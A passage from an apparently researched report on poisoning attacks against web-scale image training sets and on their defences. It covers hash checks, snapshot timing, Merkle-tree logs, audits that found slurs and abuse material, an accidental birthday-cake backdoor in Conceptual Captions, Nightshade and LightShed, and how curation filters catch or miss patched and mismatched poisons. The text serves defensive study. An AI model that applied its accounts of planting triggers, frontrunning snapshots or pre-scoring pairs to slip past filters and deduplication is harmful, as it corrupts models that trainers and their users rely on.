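The three LAION-5B lists had earlier included hashes, but only of the address and caption text, so swapping an image would not have changed the hash. DataComp CommonPool, released two months after the study's first version, did better than the other three datasets from 2023. Its table includes a hash of each image alongside the address and text, as Hong and colleagues note, and *DataComp* describes the hash as a safeguard against poisoning. CommonPool has 12.8 billion rows, so publishing hashes is feasible at the largest scale.

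A published hash is useful only if somebody compares it with the download. The two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, have no official download program, and Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular unofficial scripts for each could verify the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, but the PubFig script required users to run a separate program afterwards.

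Most people download the larger datasets with img2dataset, to which Carlini and colleagues added a hash check. The check is off by default. The program computes and stores a SHA-256 hash of every file it downloads, but it compares these with the published hashes only if the user names the column of the image list that contains the published ones. The documentation recommends the check to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it will also discard some images that are still good.

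A user can still check the images long after the download by comparing the stored hashes with the published list. The program normally shrinks each picture and keeps only the smaller copy, whose hash would never match the original's, but it records the original's hash first. The comparison works with a list of SHA-256 hashes, such as DataComp's, but works with Re-LAION-5B's MD5 hashes only if the user chose MD5 before starting the download.

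Nobody knows how many users turn the check on. The researchers can't tell from the logs of the domains they bought, because the program compares hashes on the user's own machine after the download. Most people probably keep the default setting, which is unlikely to have changed recently. As of April 2025, the program's code had last been updated in August 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Carlini and colleagues write that LAION-400M's makers also made hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

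LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child abuse images in it, and released Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion image-text pairs, in August 2024. LAION compared the hashes it had computed to guard against poisoning with lists from child-protection organisations, and removed the matching links without opening any of the pictures.

In the announcement, LAION says that comparing hashes ensures that only previously checked samples can enter a training set. This is true only for users who run the comparison, and the earlier check was against lists of known illegal images. No one had examined the images for poison. People still use the list. In June 2026, LAION's Hugging Face page for the English part showed 4,269 downloads in the previous month. The page had no dataset card, where maintainers usually explain how to use a dataset and would normally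 recommend verifying hashes.

Security agencies have since adopted the researchers' advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from the United States, Britain and New Zealand jointly advise curators to attach a hash to every item and users to discard any item that doesn't match its hash. They also advise curators to download their own datasets again periodically and to remove or flag any item that has changed.

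Downloading the pictures again is practical, since img2dataset fetched LAION-5B in seven days on ten machines. Judging the changed pictures is harder, because looking at 1.8 million of them in Conceptual Captions alone, for one second each, would take 500 hours. A curator who replaced the old hashes with new ones would save that time but also mark as valid any poisoned picture that had arrived since the last check.

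### Distributing a fixed copy

The older dataset YFCC100M, like Public Domain 12M and MONET, supplies the pictures themselves. This also prevents pictures from being lost when a website closes.

A hosted copy still needs hashes, because someone could alter it in storage or on the way to the user. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposes a single hash for a small dataset. For a large one, it proposes a separate hash for each fixed-length chunk, covering the labels as well as the data. The user can then check each chunk before training on it and download again any that doesn't match. Since the files never change for innocent reasons, this check rejects nothing the user would want to keep.

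Storage costs and copyright, two of the usual reasons for publishing only a list of URLs, make it difficult to distribute the images themselves. Hosting LAION-5B would mean paying to store hundreds of terabytes and to serve every download, and LAION stresses that it has never distributed image content. Curators can include only images that anyone may copy, as Public Domain 12M does, but that dataset has about 12 million images rather than billions.

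Distributing a list of addresses also protects privacy better than hosting copies of the images. If a woman deletes a photograph of herself from her website, anyone who later downloads from the list will not get it, whereas a hosted copy of the dataset will include it until the host removes it. Adding hashes to the list keeps this advantage.

### Shuffling or delaying snapshots

Hashes don't protect against frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot, because the curator hashes the page after the edit. The defence is to force the attacker to keep the edit in place for longer than editors need to find it. Carlini and colleagues devised two ways for Wikipedia to do this and shared them with Wikimedia researchers.

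Wikipedia could copy articles into its snapshot in random order. Editors of the English edition take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. If the copying were spread evenly over 24 hours, an attacker couldn't predict when an article would be copied, and an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of being included. The researchers say this would protect 89.5% of articles.

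The remaining 10.5% isn't comparable with the estimated 6.5% of articles that an attacker could poison with no defence in place. The 6.5% is a minimum that assumes the attacker's timing is poor, while the 10.5% is an average that ignores differences between articles, so the study doesn't show how much random order would reduce the risk. The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit after editors remove it.

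Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold the snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Editors undo about half of all bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would leave only 10% of them in place. Only corrections from trusted moderators should count, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to remove good material.

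This method helps least with articles that few people read and languages that have few moderators. It also fails if a bad edit looks reasonable to everyone who checks it. Most of the web has no moderators, so Common Crawl can't use the method. For such collections, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then need many sites, but the user would lose every picture that appears on just one.

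### Public logs of dataset versions

A user who checks every hash still has to trust whoever supplied the list. A dishonest maintainer, or someone who broke into the maintainer's account, could change the hashes or send one user a different list from the one everyone else gets. Carlini and colleagues propose public logs modelled on Certificate Transparency, a system that records the security certificates issued to websites so that anyone can spot a false one. A maintainer would enter each version of the dataset in a log that allows additions but no changes or deletions.

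The log can hold a single hash in place of the dataset or the full list of hashes. Dropbox's *Content Hash* shows a simple way to condense many hashes into one. Software cuts a file into blocks of 4 megabytes, computes the SHA-256 hash of each block, joins the hashes end to end and hashes the result. But to check a single block against the final hash, a user needs the hashes of all the other blocks. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs.

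Take a dataset of four images: a bus ($x_1$), a dog ($x_2$), a banana ($x_3$) and a kitchen ($x_4$). The maintainer computes

$$h_i=H(x_i),\qquad h_{12}=H(h_1\,\|\,h_2),\qquad h_{34}=H(h_3\,\|\,h_4),\qquad R=H(h_{12}\,\|\,h_{34})$$

where $\|$ means joining two hashes end to end. The last result, $R$, is the root of the tree, and it is all that the maintainer needs to put in the log.

To check a downloaded copy of the banana picture, a user needs two hashes from the maintainer, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The user hashes the picture, joins the result to $h_4$ and hashes again, which should give $h_{34}$. Joining $h_{12}$ to that and hashing once more should give $R$. If someone has swapped the picture, all three hashes will be wrong, and the last won't match the log. The maintainer can't hide the swap by sending false values for $h_4$ or $h_{12}$, because finding values that still lead to $R$ would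 mean breaking the hash function.

Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to what the user needs. For LAION-5B, the user would need 33 hashes, or about one kilobyte, instead of a 187-gigabyte list. In a real dataset, each $h_i$ would cover the address and caption as well as the picture, so the check would also detect a changed caption.

If the maintainer later removes the dog, the new version has a different root, and the log keeps both. A user with the old version can still verify it, and two users can compare roots to see whether they have the same version. However, a log would record a poisoned version just as it would a clean one. It helps to expose a maintainer who quietly changes the data or gives different people different lists, but only if somebody checks. Carlini and colleagues suggest similar logs for download programs, since a tampered copy of img2dataset could skip the hash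 check without the user noticing.

Permanent records are a problem when a dataset contains something that nobody should be able to look up. LAION removed 2,236 links to suspected abuse images, but a public archive of every version would preserve them. (It removed tens of millions of other links at the same time so that comparing the old and new lists wouldn't reveal the illegal ones.) The joint guidance recommends append-only databases where feasible but allows for the possibility that owners may need to delete old material. A Merkle tree permits such deletions because the maintainer can delete the dog's row and keep only $h_2$, which is enough to recompute the old root.

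## What audits have found inside existing image datasets

A matching hash shows that a user has the same picture as the curator, but not that the picture was harmless. Checking that requires examining the dataset itself. Three audits of well-known image datasets found serious problems that had gone unnoticed for one to twelve years. None of the auditors was looking for a deliberate attack, but their results give some idea of how long a poison could stay hidden and what might reveal it.

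### 80 Million Tiny Images

In 2008, researchers at MIT and New York University published 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of 79,302,017 colour pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They searched seven image search engines for each of about 75,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and labelled each picture with the noun they had used to find it.

The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset took its labels from WordNet, which contains slurs, so some of the labels were slurs. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) counted the pictures under several of these labels and reproduced examples. According to them, nobody had audited the dataset in its twelve years of existence. News coverage followed, and within about a week the dataset's creators withdrew it and asked everyone who had a copy to delete it.

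*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes the makers' notice, which says the dataset was so large and its images so small that people could have trouble recognising what they showed. Looking at each image for one second would have taken 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work. But reading the labels at the same speed would have taken about 21 hours, and would have been enough to reveal the problem. Reading labels is unlikely to expose poisoned images, since an attacker would choose an ordinary label such as "banana".

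Prabhu and Birhane also examined the pictures in the 1,000-category version of ImageNet. They had models estimate, among other things, how likely each picture was to be pornographic, and used the results to help compile a list of pornographic and voyeuristic pictures by hand. Combining models with manual review makes large audits practical, but it requires access to the pictures. Outsiders do not have access to private collections like JFT-300M, which reportedly holds more than 300 million pictures.

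### Illegal images in LAION-5B

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began examining LAION-5B in September 2023 and published his results that December. Fortune (2023) reports that another researcher had tipped him off after seeing worrying keywords in the descriptions of some images.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined four methods to look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM):

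- PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash developed by Microsoft, found near matches to known abuse images.
- Cryptographic hashes found exact copies of known images.
- Nearest-neighbour searches started from a confirmed image and returned the pictures whose embeddings were most similar to it.
- Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise a type of content, looked for abuse images that might be on no list.

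According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never viewed the abuse images. They reported the matches to child-protection organisations, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed those matches where it could.

The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) says that the search covered more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the dataset. 404 Media reported that the search found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside experts validated 1,008. In one segment of the dataset, PhotoDNA produced 27 matches, and a nearest-neighbour search on those 27 returned 2,773 results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

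The 1,008 validated instances amount to one in 5.8 million entries. Someone checking images at random would have had to look at about 17 million for a 95% chance of seeing one. Thiel found them much faster because he could compare entries against lists of known images.

LAION had filtered LAION-5B for illegal material before releasing it. It withdrew the dataset when the findings were published and took eight months to prepare Re-LAION-5B. LAION complains that its response was delayed because it learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

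LAION checked its stored hashes against lists from the Canadian centre, the Internet Watch Foundation (a British organisation that works to remove such images from the web) and Thiel.

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total links removed as matches | | 2,236 |

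The three rows add up to more than the total, presumably because the lists overlap. The two large lists account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so at least 1,089 came only from Thiel's much shorter list. His search probably did better because PhotoDNA and the nearest-neighbour searches could find altered copies, whereas LAION's comparison required identical files.

LAION calls its count of 2,236 links to abuse images an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and says the count refutes claims of many thousands. Thiel's team had called its own, smaller count "a significant undercount". LAION's bound holds only for images that its partners already knew about. Comparing hashes can't show how many unreported abuse images there are, because those images would be on none of the lists.

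LAION therefore also removed pictures that its software had rated as very probably unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. This removed about 65 million links, or about 29,000 for every match with the lists. Most of the known abuse images had scored above the cut-off of 0.95, but LAION logged 92 samples that scored below it. LAION concludes that current filters alone aren't reliable enough and recommends using the lists as well.

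A poisoned dataset could pass all of these list comparisons. Child-protection organisations have collected millions of hashes because the same abuse images circulate repeatedly. A poisoner can make new images for each attack, and these won't be on any list, so a defender should expect no matches whether or not the data is poisoned.

The nearest-neighbour search is more useful, but the defender needs one confirmed example to start from. If a targeted attack plants many copies of one photograph, searching from one copy should find the others. The search might also find unrelated photographs that share a pasted patch, but only if the model gives the patch enough weight to place those photographs close together, as a backdoored model does.

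### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues found what looks like an accidental backdoor in Conceptual Captions 3M, about seven years after its release. They were testing a detector for pictures with unusually isolated embeddings. They ran it on their copy of the dataset, to which they had added no poison, and checked the highest-ranked pictures by hand.

Some were placeholders with the message that the image was no longer available, and a hash check would have removed them. The original picture had been replaced while its address and caption stayed the same, which is a harmless case of the change that a split-view attacker makes on purpose.

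Near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", appeared 798 times among the 2.3 million pairs that Huang and colleagues could still download, or roughly 0.03% of the data. Nobody appears to have planted them, but CLIP learns from repetition whether or not it is deliberate. Carlini and Terzis needed only 300 poisoned pairs in the same dataset to create a backdoor that worked half the time.

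To test whether models had learned to treat the cake as a trigger, Huang and colleagues used software that reconstructs a possible trigger from a trained model. They then pasted the reconstructed pattern onto ImageNet test pictures. The pattern made their own model, trained on Conceptual Captions 3M, match 92.38% of the pictures to the cake caption. They repeated the test on a model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. That model was trained on the larger Conceptual Captions 12M, and it matched 98.92% of the pictures to the cake caption.

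These percentages are for patterns optimised by software, and the original cake pictures might work less well. Software can also find patterns that mislead a model with no backdoor, so a high success rate doesn't by itself prove that a model has one. The stronger evidence is that Huang and colleagues recognised the birthday cake in the patterns from both models. The count of 798 applies only to the smaller dataset, so it doesn't show how often the cake appeared in the OpenCLIP model's training data.

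If the backdoor is real, an attacker could use it without poisoning anything, simply by adding the cake pattern to a picture.

### Nightshade, a poison for artists

Some people openly poison their own pictures. *Nightshade*, the University of Chicago's image-poisoning tool, is meant for artists and companies who don't want image generators trained on their work.

The tool starts with an ordinary picture, say of a dog, and its accurate caption. It changes the pixels slightly so that an image generator represents the picture much as it would a cat, while a person still sees a dog. A generator trained on enough of these pictures produces cats when users ask for dogs. The altered pictures are clean-label poisons, but the attack has no hidden trigger, so it affects everyone who asks the model for a dog.

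*Nightshade* reports tests on four image generators. The researchers trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures and updated three existing ones, including two versions of Stable Diffusion, with 100,000 new pictures each. About 100 altered pictures were enough for an attack on a single concept to succeed. A simpler attack, which paired pictures of cats with captions about dogs, needed 500 to 1,000. A CLIP classifier and 185 human participants judged the results. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled the pictures generated for "puppy" and "husky".

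When the researchers attacked 250 concepts in one model, using 100 pictures for each, its output became poor even for unrelated requests. They added 25,000 poisoned pictures to 100,000 clean ones, so a fifth of the new training data was poisoned. Even the attack on a single concept had a poisoning rate of about 0.1%, far higher than in the largest CLIP experiments. None of the tests involved training a generator from scratch on hundreds of millions of pictures.

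In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisons needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, averaging about 2% of them. If that held at web scale, a concept with 240,000 related pictures would need about 4,800 poisons. By contrast, 250 documents were enough in the language-model result, however much clean text there was. One possible reason for the difference is that Nightshade has to outweigh what the model learns from clean pictures of dogs, whereas a backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in clean data.

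The download figure given earlier comes from Nightshade's makers, who also report discussing the tool's use with several companies. Downloads don't show how many altered pictures people published or whether any were used to train a model.

### Detecting Nightshade

Nightshade's developers tested some common filters against it. One removed pictures on which a clean model had an unusually high loss, and another removed pictures that matched their captions poorly. Each caught 47% of the poisoned pictures while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean ones. The caption filter caught 89% in a simpler attack that used mismatched captions. The developers had added 300 Nightshade pictures, and the 159 left after the loss filter were still enough for the attack to succeed.

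Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, did far better by using the tool itself to learn what its alterations look like. Anyone can run Nightshade on clean pictures to get pairs of the same picture with and without the poison. LightShed trains a neural network on these pairs to reconstruct the alteration. To check a new picture, the network estimates what a tool may have added, and LightShed flags the picture if the entropy of this estimate, a measure of how varied its values are, exceeds a threshold (*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, 2025). LightShed then subtracts the estimate to recover something close to the original.

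In the tests, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged no clean ones. Real web data is more varied, and one false alarm per 10,000 pictures would flag 585,000 in a dataset the size of LAION-5B. Someone who only wanted clean training data could discard those with little loss, but an auditor trying to establish whether anyone had poisoned the dataset would have to pick out a few hundred real poisons from among them.

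*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) points out that LightShed also needs a public tool to learn from. If an attacker keeps the method private, the defender has no pairs to train on. Foerster and colleagues report that a single trained model can recognise alterations from different tools, but the ones they name, Nightshade and the style-protection tool Glaze, were both public. LightShed can recognise new pictures made by a familiar method, which a hash list can't do, but its results don't show that it would recognise pictures made by an unfamiliar method.

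### The dispute over poisoning as protection

Artists have few other ways to keep their work out of training sets. They can join opt-out lists or put instructions for crawlers on their websites, but nobody has to obey these, and artists can't reliably tell who has. Nightshade's makers argue that poison gives companies a reason to respect such requests, because it could damage a model that is expensive to retrain. They hope this will push companies to pay for licences. They also argue that the tool would be useful even if companies could detect it, because a company that threw out every Nightshade picture would be doing what the artists wanted.

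LightShed weakens this last argument because a company could use it to remove the poison from the pictures and train on them anyway. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) describes the tools artists use as giving "only a false sense of protection". An artist who trusted these tools might publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. In a University of Cambridge article, Foerster, one of the LightShed researchers, says that creators need to know they are still at risk and calls for better tools to protect them.

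Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025) warn in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* that people with permission to use the pictures might also train on poisoned data without knowing it. Small research groups are probably the most affected, since a large company can more easily afford to run a detector over everything it collects. Nightshade therefore seems most likely to harm trainers who don't know about it or can't filter it out, and these may not be the companies that artists are most worried about.

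### Watermarks for declared poisons

Zhu and colleagues propose that anyone who poisons data for protection should add a hidden mark that authorised users could detect with a secret key. The key $\zeta$ is a list of numbers, one for each of the $d$ colour values in a picture $x$. The mark changes $q$ of those values by at most $\epsilon$ each, in the directions set by the key. To check a picture, the user multiplies each colour value by its number in the key and adds the results to get the score $\zeta^{T}x$.

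Suppose a third party adds the mark after the owner has poisoned the picture. Zhu and colleagues prove that if

$$q\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon}\sqrt{2d\ln\frac{1}{\omega}}$$

then, with probability at least $1-2\omega$, a marked picture scores above $\tfrac{3}{4}q\epsilon$ and a clean one below $\tfrac{1}{4}q\epsilon$. A threshold between the two tells them apart.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the mark may change each value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a 98% guarantee requires changing about 75,000, or half of them. A second theorem lowers this to about 37,000 if the owner adds the poison and the mark together and keeps them on separate values. Both results assume a different key for every picture, but Zhu and colleagues also prove versions in which one key covers a whole dataset.

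In one example, a company publishes poisoned video frames for research on self-driving cars. An approved laboratory receives a key, checks the files and removes the poison. Anyone else can download the same frames but can't train a good model on them.

This could work for a dataset with an owner and a list of approved users. But someone who scrapes billions of pictures from the web has no agreement with most of the pictures' owners and has none of the keys. An attacker has no reason to add a mark, so an unmarked picture isn't necessarily safe.

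### When an audit finds nothing

How reassuring a clean audit is depends on how likely it was to miss a poison. Let $m$ be the probability that the audit finds nothing in a dataset that someone has poisoned. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then

$$\text{odds of poison after a clean audit}=m\times\text{odds before it}$$

For a hash list and a newly made poison, $m$ is 1, so the audit does not change the odds of an attack. For the earlier spot check of 30,000 pictures out of 3 million, $m$ is about 5% if there are 300 poisons and the inspector recognises each on sight, so a clean result cuts the odds of such an attack to about a twentieth of what they were. With only three poisons, $m$ is 97%, so a clean result barely changes the odds.

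The value of $m$ also depends on what the auditors look for. Carlini and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions 3M for pictures that had changed on sites with new owners, so they could not have found the birthday cake pictures unless those had also changed in this way.

A clean result also covers only the copy the auditors examined. Huang and colleagues had 2.3 million pairs, so someone who downloaded all 3.3 million in 2018 has about a million images the detector never scored. Later downloads may differ too, and users can check for this only if the auditors publish a hash of every file they examined.

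For most real datasets, nobody knows $m$. Auditors could estimate it by having a colleague hide test poisons in a copy of the dataset before the audit. If they found 95 of 100, they could reasonably expect to find most real poisons of the same kind. The test wouldn't measure how well they find kinds of poison that the colleague hadn't thought of.

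## Curation and records of origin as defences

The compilers of an image dataset discard most of the pictures they find before any audit. They do this to make models more accurate, so any protection against poisoning is a by-product. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) identify three prevalent automatic pipelines: LAION's, DataComp's, and the one Meta's researchers built for DINOv2, a model that learns from pictures without captions. They warn that all three rely on large amounts of unvetted material.

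Three poisons show what each pipeline would stop:

- The patched bus is a photograph of a bus with the checkerboard patch and a caption about a banana.
- The patched banana is a clean-label poison, a real banana with the patch and an accurate caption.
- The copied dog is a targeted poison, one photograph of a dog repeated under various captions about bananas.

### LAION: matching pictures to captions

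LAION's software drops image-caption pairs if the caption has fewer than five characters or the image file is smaller than 5 kilobytes. An attacker can easily avoid both filters. The software then scores each remaining pair by the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings from OpenAI's CLIP model, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues kept pairs that scored at least 0.28 if the caption was in English and at least 0.26 if it was in another language.

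The patched bus will most likely fail, because OpenAI's model has not been trained to link the patch with bananas. The copied dog should also fail, but the patched banana should pass.

The model and the cut-offs are public, so an attacker can score pairs in advance and publish only the ones that pass. Some mismatched pairs will get through this way, though probably not many.

LAION ran its image-caption similarity filter before any split-view attacker swapped a picture, but users could run it again on the pictures they download. LAION's list includes each pair's original score, so a drop from 0.33 to 0.10, for example, would suggest that somebody had replaced the picture. This check would catch a banana picture replaced with a picture of a bus, but not one replaced with a banana picture that has a trigger patch added.

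### DataComp: competing filters

DataComp is a contest in choosing training data. Its organisers extracted about 88 billion distinct pairs of image URLs and captions from Common Crawl, tried to download 40 billion of the images and got 16.8 billion. They removed sexual or otherwise unsafe material and near-duplicates of test images, then randomly sampled 12.8 billion pairs as the common pool. Entrants choose a subset of this pool, and the organisers' fixed code trains a CLIP model on it and tests the model on 38 tasks.

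The organisers also tried some simple filters of their own. The table gives *DataComp*'s results for a pool of 1.28 billion pairs. Nobody added poison to the pool, so the last two columns are predictions based on how each filter works.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Patched bus, copied dog | Patched banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,280 million | 45.9% | Pass | Passes |
| Basic: English, caption length, image size | 298 million | 51.6% | Pass | Passes |
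| Caption names an ImageNet category | 317 million | 56.1% | Pass | Passes |
| Picture resembles ImageNet pictures | 293 million | 57.2% | Pass | Passes |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 384 million | 57.8% | Probably fail | Probably passes |
| Resembles ImageNet and top 30% by CLIP score | 140 million | 63.1% | Probably fail | Probably passes |

Buses, dogs and bananas are ImageNet categories, so the filters based on ImageNet don't exclude them. Only the CLIP score compares a picture with its caption. The strictest filter produced the best model, and at full scale the organisers used it to make DataComp-1B, a dataset of 1.4 billion pairs. A CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B classified 79.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly.

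The contest gives entrants no reason to defend against poisoning, because none of the 38 tasks tests for backdoors and a backdoored model can perform as well on clean images as any other model.

Strict filtering can even raise the poisoning rate. If a filter keeps a share $s_p$ of the poisoned pairs and a share $s_c$ of the clean ones, a small poisoning rate $p$ becomes roughly

$$p'\approx p\,\frac{s_p}{s_c}$$

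The strictest filter in the table keeps about 11% of all pairs. If it kept every patched banana image, their share of the data would grow about ninefold. If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs regardless of the dataset's size, this larger share would not make the attack easier, but the filter would not have made it harder either.

Later filters are models trained to select image-text pairs. *HyperCLIP* (2024) describes one that was trained on 357 million human-verified pairs and then used to select 1.2 billion pairs from DataComp. Such a filter could inherit a backdoor from its training data, so the human checks have some security value, but checking 357 million pairs at one second each would take about 99,000 hours.

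### Who loses pictures to the caption filter

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues ran DataComp's top-30% CLIP filter on 12.8 million image-caption pairs. The filter kept 48% of English captions but only about 20% of captions in other languages, and it generally kept a smaller share of non-Western languages than of Western ones. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample before filtering, which implies roughly 57% afterwards. OpenAI's CLIP learned from English captions, so it often can't tell whether a caption in another language fits the image.

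The filter also removed captions containing words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" at higher rates than captions with other identity words. Among pictures with a single face, those that software labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and 64% after. The researchers caution that these labels are estimates and that the groups' pictures may come from sites with different captioning practices. Whatever the cause, a trainer who raises the cut-off to stop more poison will probably lose more of these groups' pictures.

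### DINOv2: pictures like trusted ones

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) selected images for *DINOv2* without using captions. They searched a pool of about 1.3 billion web images for ones similar to those in trusted "seed" datasets, including ImageNet. They removed near-copies within the pool, which left 1.1 billion images, and then removed images too similar to those in their test datasets, which left 744 million.

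For each picture in the main ImageNet set, the software retrieved the 32 pictures with the closest embeddings. For each picture in a larger version of ImageNet, it retrieved four. For small seed datasets, it sorted the pool into 100,000 clusters and drew up to 10,000 pictures from each cluster that matched more than three seeds, with a limit of one million per seed dataset. The final set, which also included some seed datasets whole, had 142 million pictures.

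Without captions, the patched bus and the copied dog can't teach a model anything about bananas, so attacks on models trained without captions have to work through the pictures alone. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reproduced two such attacks in small experiments. One succeeded every time on an undefended model, and the other almost never did.

Retrieval added about 125 million pictures, or at most 17% of the 744 million available. If an attacker posted pictures at random, at least 83% of them would be left out on average. But ImageNet is public, so an attacker can take new photographs that resemble its pictures. Removing near-copies would catch a doctored ImageNet picture but not a new photograph of a similar subject. Nobody seems to have tested how often such photographs get into the training set.

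The choice of seeds limits what the dataset covers, because places and objects unlike any seed have little chance of inclusion. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) notes that the seeds come from sources closely aligned with the tasks used to test the model. The seeds include pictures of pets, cars, flowers and aircraft, and about 3.8 million pictures were retrieved because they resemble pictures of Oxford, Paris or Amsterdam.

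The method is still in use. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a simplified version that retrieved about 143 million pictures from a private pool of 2 billion. The paper also says that DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, used 1.7 billion pictures from a pool of about 17 billion.

### How much poison survives in experiments

Li and colleagues tested a CLIP-score filter against 19 kinds of poisoning attack. Eight of them targeted models that learn to match images with text, in most cases trained on 100,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions. The filter removed about 4% to 5% of the clean pairs.

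| Attack | Poison removed | Clean pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 4.8% |
| MM-Poison | 99.7% | 4.7% |
| BadCLIP | 97.7% | 3.6% |
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 4.6% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 4.1% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 4.9% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| C² Attack | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The filter removed nearly all the poison from Carlini and Terzis's targeted and patch attacks, in which the captions don't fit the pictures. It did badly against attacks whose image-caption pairs look plausible. For the C² Attack, it removed clean pairs at almost five times the rate of poisoned ones, which slightly raised the poisoning rate. Across all 19 attacks, including those on chatbots that answer questions about pictures, it removed an average of 37% of the poison.

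LAION's filter is much stricter. It drops about 90% of all pairs and would presumably remove more poison of every kind, though it is hard to predict how much more from these figures. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) shows how much the threshold can matter in a related method, which sorts pairs using the model being trained. Loosening the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 let in 8 times as much poison on one dataset and 17 times as much on another.

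Removing most of the poison may not stop an attack. Li and colleagues designed a more elaborate filter, which caught 91% of the ToxicTextCLIP poisons in their main test. In a separate check, they removed only the poisons it had detected, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. Removing all the poisons cut this to under 2%. *Nightshade* similarly reports that discarding the poisoned pictures that a caption filter caught lowered its attack's success by less than 4%.

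Some curators replace web captions with ones written by a model. This should help against the patched bus, which the model would probably caption as a bus. But it lowered Nightshade's success by less than 6%, because the model still captions a poisoned picture of a dog as a dog.

Watching for a sudden rise in pictures of one concept also works poorly. The Nightshade researchers compared pairs of random 500,000-entry samples from LAION-5B and found that more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30%. Adding 300 poisoned pictures changed the frequency of most concepts by less than 30%.

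No published experiment appears to have run known poisoned samples through the full LAION, DataComp or DINOv2 curation pipeline and counted how many remained. Such an experiment would be inexpensive because it would not require training a model. DataComp's smallest pool, with 12.8 million image-text pairs, would be enough for a first test.

### Removing duplicates

Web datasets contain many copies of the same pictures. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicates in LAION-5B.

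To find near-copies, Oquab and colleagues used a model trained to recognise altered versions of the same picture. For each picture, their software found the 64 most similar ones and linked it to any with a similarity score above 0.6. It then kept one picture from each linked group.

Removing near-duplicate images is a good defence against the copied dog image, because it reduces a thousand copies to one. It would also have reduced the 798 near-identical images of birthday cakes in Conceptual Captions to a handful at most. DataComp's pipeline removes a pair as a duplicate only if both the address and the caption match, so it keeps copies of an image that are hosted at different addresses.

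In the split-view test on LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 different pictures with copies of one photograph. The compilers couldn't have caught this by removing duplicates, because the originals were all different when they checked. Users would have to remove duplicates again after downloading.

Backdoor poisons are harder to catch by removing near-duplicates. Photographs of a bus and a kitchen are still different images when the same patch is added to both, so the software shouldn't link them. If the attacker patched a photograph taken from the web, the result is a near-copy of the original, and the software will keep only one of the two, possibly the poisoned one. Attackers can also crop or distort copies until they score below the similarity threshold, although more heavily altered copies may work less well as targeted poison.

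Removing duplicates loses relatively little coverage. For image-text training, the main loss is captions, since copies of a famous painting may have descriptions in a dozen languages and the dataset keeps only one. Linking can also merge pictures that aren't copies, because if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are grouped together. Passport photographs, scanned forms and satellite images of farmland seem likely to be merged this way, but Oquab and colleagues don't say how often it happened.

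### Limiting and comparing sources

Curators can also limit how many pictures they accept from one website. If each site may contribute at most $m$ pictures, an attacker who needs $n$ poisoned pictures must control at least $n/m$ sites. With a limit of ten, 300 poisoned pictures require 30 sites, which would cost $300 a year at an assumed $10 per domain.

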